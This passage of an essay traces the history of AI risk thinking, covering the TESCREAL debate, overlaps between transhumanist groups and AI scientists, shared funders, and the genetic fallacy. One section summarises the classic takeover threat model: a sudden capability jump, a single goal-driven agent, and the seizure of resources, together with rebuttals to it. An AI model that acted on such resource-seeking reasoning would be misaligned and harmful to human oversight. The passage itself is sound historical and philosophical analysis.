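Ozy Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, that the label is useful for explaining arguments in Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about almost everything.

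Brennan objects that Torres treats the shared premises of a debate as a single creed. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or colonise space. Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change.

The complaint about the single creed is fair, and Gebru had partly accepted it in the *Truthdig* conversation. She said the later members of the bundle need not be transhumanists, though she thought they all wanted to maximise something. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, raised a similar doubt by asking Torres whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

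Brennan's claim about facts goes too far. Two people can agree that a project carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction and still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it, if only one of them counts all the people who might live in later centuries.

Brennan ends by arguing that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". This argument is no better than dismissing AI risk because transhumanists worried about it. Torres may be wrong to oppose economic growth, but that does not make the history of transhumanism false.

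In the summary of a later article, *TESCREAL*, Torres repeats the claim that Brennan disputed, calling the bundle a single "movement" dating from the early 1990s, and does not mention Brennan. Torres also defends the framework there as a way to study the "root causes" of the race to build AGI. Brennan names none of the four pioneers, though they would have been good examples because they shared most of the premises and disagreed about the danger.

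### Histories that draw a single line

Grba, an artist and scholar hostile to most speculation about AI, does not separate the scientists from the enthusiasts. He traces the idea of runaway AI from von Neumann and Good to Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge, and connects their singularity to transhumanism and the academic study of existential risk. He does not include Minsky in this sequence. Grba adds that von Neumann, who comes first in it, considered the idea in the mid-1940s and rejected it.

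Grba describes the singularity as a "benevolent" merger of people and machines. This description fits Kurzweil's view, but Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results, and Moravec expected machines from space to overrun a helpless Earth. A history that attributes the same vision to all three cannot explain why some of their readers became frightened.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the opposite mistake by listing Kurzweil with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hinton among those who warn that AGI threatens humanity's survival. Kurzweil did defend Bill Joy against people who thought the dangers were remote, but he has always expected the benefits to be greater, so Burden and colleagues describe him more accurately.

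In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) begin with the singularitarians and follow their reasoning well beyond the movement. They find three reasons in Vinge's 1993 essay for expecting a transformed world: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition that makes people unwilling to stop. Later writers kept using these reasons even when they avoided the word "singularity". Fisher and Severini also describe Kurzweil as both a "decorated inventor" and an "avowed Singularitarian".

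The American historian Henry Adams was a forerunner who belonged to neither lineage, since he had no computers and no ties to transhumanists. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended it to thought, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Anyone who extrapolates an exponential trend far enough may arrive at something like a singularity, so a resemblance between two forecasts is poor evidence that one came from the other.

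### Five kinds of link

A science and a subculture can be connected through people, texts, venues, money or arguments, and each kind of link proves something different.

Moravec worked in both lineages, running a robot laboratory and writing for *Extropy*. Such a career proves that ideas could have travelled between them, but people often keep different parts of their lives apart. Work in one lineage that cites or builds on work from the other is better evidence, because a citation shows who drew on whom and when. Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec's *Mind Children*, so on that point a roboticist influenced a novelist.

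The groups are connected when they attend the same conferences, write for the same journals or receive money from the same donor. A shared conference programme proves little unless someone recorded what the speakers said to each other, as the *Journal of Transhumanism* did when it printed Moravec's answers to Hanson and Sandberg.

An argument connects the two lineages when the same reasoning appears in both, step by step. This kind of link matters most for deciding where AI risk thought came from. It is also the hardest to establish, because two people can reach the same idea independently, as Moravec and Finney apparently did with their equations for the singularity.

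| Figure | Post held | Transhumanist activity | View of the danger | Documented later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Professor at MIT; co-founded its AI laboratory | Extropian keynote; Alcor's advisory board | Warned in 1984; welcomed successors in 1994 | *Compute!* cited his support for Drexler |
| Moravec | Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute | Extropian keynote; articles in *Extropy* | Called machines a threat but wanted them built | Vinge and Joy drew on his forecasts |
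| Vinge | San Diego State University | Talk at an Extropian conference | Thought extinction possible | Inspired Yudkowsky |
| Kurzweil | Inventor; joined Google in 2012 | Extropian keynote; Singularity University | Expects benefits to outweigh harm | Joy's essay of 2000 |
| Goertzel | University posts, then his own companies | Chaired Humanity+ | Thought catastrophe possible, not likely | Spread the term "AGI" |
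| Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Spoke at the Singularity Summit | Took extinction seriously | Proposed the term "AGI" to Goertzel |
| Bostrom | Founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association | Saw both utopia and extinction as possible | *Superintelligence* attracted researchers and funding |
| Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | Wrote for the Extropians' mailing list | Welcomed superintelligence, then feared it | Burden and colleagues credit him with early formal work |

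All eight people in the table took part in a transhumanist or singularitarian group or event, and five of them held university posts. But the table cannot show how common such careers were, because it includes only people chosen for their double roles and leaves out the thousands of AI researchers in the same period who never spoke at an Extropian conference.

The last column also mixes different kinds of influence. Joy used Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts in his own argument. *Compute!* used only Minsky's reputation, and Goertzel and Legg named a goal that others already had.

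### Who paid

Peter Thiel is the clearest shared funder. He gave money to the Singularity Institute, and his firm was an early backer of DeepMind. That investment clearly helped DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI when few investors would consider it.

Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, also gave to both sides. Goodwin Procter, the law firm MIT hired to investigate his donations, reported in January 2020 that the university had received ten gifts from him between 2002 and 2017, totaling $850,000. The first was $100,000 for Minsky's research. The *New York Times* reported in July 2019 that one of Epstein's charities had given $20,000 in 2011 to the World Transhumanist Association, by then called Humanity+.

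These gifts are evidence of Epstein's interests, but they explain very little about where the ideas came from. Minsky published his warning about machine goals in 1984 and his article on replacing the brain in 1994, well before the 2002 gift. The transhumanist association was 13 years old when it received the $20,000.

The pioneers also received public money. Government agencies funded Moravec's laboratory to develop robots that could navigate, but his salary also left him free to write about mind children.

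### Does the overlap refute the account?

Minsky's career is the strongest evidence against the two-lineage account. He co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, which named artificial intelligence, and he also addressed the Extropians and advised a cryonics company. A history that assigns Dartmouth to science and cryonics to the subculture has to put him in both. The two lineages also share texts. Vinge's 1993 essay quotes Good, uses Moravec's estimates, and appears both in academic histories and in the Extropians' arguments.

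The passage that inspired Yudkowsky was in a collection of Vinge's stories published in 1987, six years before the essay in which Vinge quoted Good. It shows that Vinge influenced Yudkowsky, but not that Vinge passed on Good's argument. That link is therefore unsupported in a chain that runs from Good to Vinge, then to Yudkowsky and Bostrom's book.

Defenders of separate lineages can answer that a scientist's popular book is not a scientific result, and that scientists can promote transhumanism without making it part of their science. Other roboticists could check whether the Stanford Cart had crossed the room, but nobody could test the claim that robots would inherit the earth. Minsky won the Turing Award for his part in creating AI, not for his views on replacing human brains. When the field's professional society asked a panel about the singularity in 2008 and 2009, most panel members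 were sceptical.

This is a good answer, but it also weakens the case for the scientific lineage, because the warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good were not results of the discipline either. Without speculation, that lineage is nearly empty before the 2000s. If speculation counts, *Mind Children* belongs in it as much as Turing's talk does.

Turing and Wiener did not belong to a movement that hoped for superhuman machines, so someone might still separate them from the pioneers who did. But that difference is in what they wanted and doesn't affect how scientific their warnings were.

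### Two communities that kept meeting

On a third reading, the lineages were distinct but repeatedly joined. Scientists and transhumanists used different standards to decide whom to take seriously. A roboticist needed working machines and papers that reviewers would accept, while an Extropian needed arguments that held up to criticism on the mailing list. In the *Truthdig* conversation, Gebru recalled that people who wanted to save the world from superintelligence were "fringe" when she first met them more than ten years earlier, and that many in the field laughed at such warnings.

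The two groups nevertheless met at several events, including the NASA symposium of 1993, the Extropian conferences, the Stanford debate of 2000 and the Singularity Summit of 2010, where Legg and Hassabis met Thiel. The meeting with Thiel had far larger consequences than the others, most of which changed little. The Stanford debate, for instance, did not prevent the scepticism of 2009.

This reading explains why the same names keep appearing without treating everyone as a member of one movement. But "distinct but joined" could describe almost any two groups, so the reading is informative only if it rules something out. It implies that people in one community could have come to worry about loss of control without the other. Wiener did so decades before the Extropians existed. Hinton and Bengio are less clear examples, because Bostrom and others had published such arguments before the two men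 changed their minds.

The two-lineage account would be doubtful if the missing early years of the Extropians' mailing list contained regular discussions with AI researchers. There may then have been only one community, whose members had different day jobs.

### Why origin does not settle the argument

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose would be just as good if an anonymous Extropian had written it, and Turing's fame does not make machines any more likely to take control. Bostrom's 1996 email is good evidence about Bostrom and the mailing list, but not about whether the orthogonality thesis is true.

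Burden and colleagues show how critics can test an argument without asking who started it. They summarize the early case for AI risk as assuming that progress would come in a sudden jump, that it would produce a single general agent pursuing a goal, and that almost any goal would lead the agent to seize resources. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that progress would probably be gradual, but he did not think this made catastrophe clearly less likely. Drexler, who had been a keynote speaker for the Extropians, proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services instead of one agent. One of the main challenges to the argument therefore also came from the Extropians' circle.

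The researcher Ben Garfinkel attacked the assumption about goals, arguing that engineers might choose a safe goal for an AI system even if most possible goals are dangerous. He compared this to designing an aeroplane. Most possible designs have at least one window open, since only one combination has every window closed, but passengers are unlikely to fly with a window open because engineers choose the design. The reply is that engineers know how to close a window but do not yet know how to choose an AI system's goals reliably. Neither argument depends on transhumanism.

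Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on their historical claims, including those about eugenics. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they write that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Many people who fear AGI believe something similar.

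### When origin is still relevant

Where a claim comes from matters when people rely on someone's judgement instead of an argument. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. According to Fisher and Severini, less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the world must take the warnings of "scientists and experts" seriously. The statement contained almost no reasoning to check, so it was sensible to ask who had signed it, what they knew, and whether their expertise covered the future as well as current systems.

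If Moravec was wrong about the brain, Vinge and others who used his estimates were wrong too, so their agreement does not independently confirm his view. A group can also share a blind spot. Grba points out that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries, who may overlook dangers that other people would notice. That is a reason to consult more people, but it does not show what the scholars have missed.

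Interests deserve similar treatment. Grba suspects that large AI companies talk about extinction because strict licences would keep out smaller rivals. Andreessen makes nearly the same accusation, calling some of those who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists", but he invests in AI and so has money at stake too. Hinton has said that he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed", but even if that explains his worry, it does not refute it.

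*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that origin affects which problems people study. Silva and Oduro accept the TESCREAL history and argue that it helps explain why AI safety researchers neglect harm to Black people. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject.

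The classification produces part of this contrast. Each paper could belong to only one class, and Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore usually be classed as ethics, even if its authors also considered it safety research.

Their figures also suggest that the neglect of race extends well beyond AI safety. They found 254 papers focused on race, 55 per cent of them at the three ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the other seven conferences, or roughly one in 600. Most of the 67,582 were ordinary machine learning research, and few of their authors can have taken their priorities from the Extropians.
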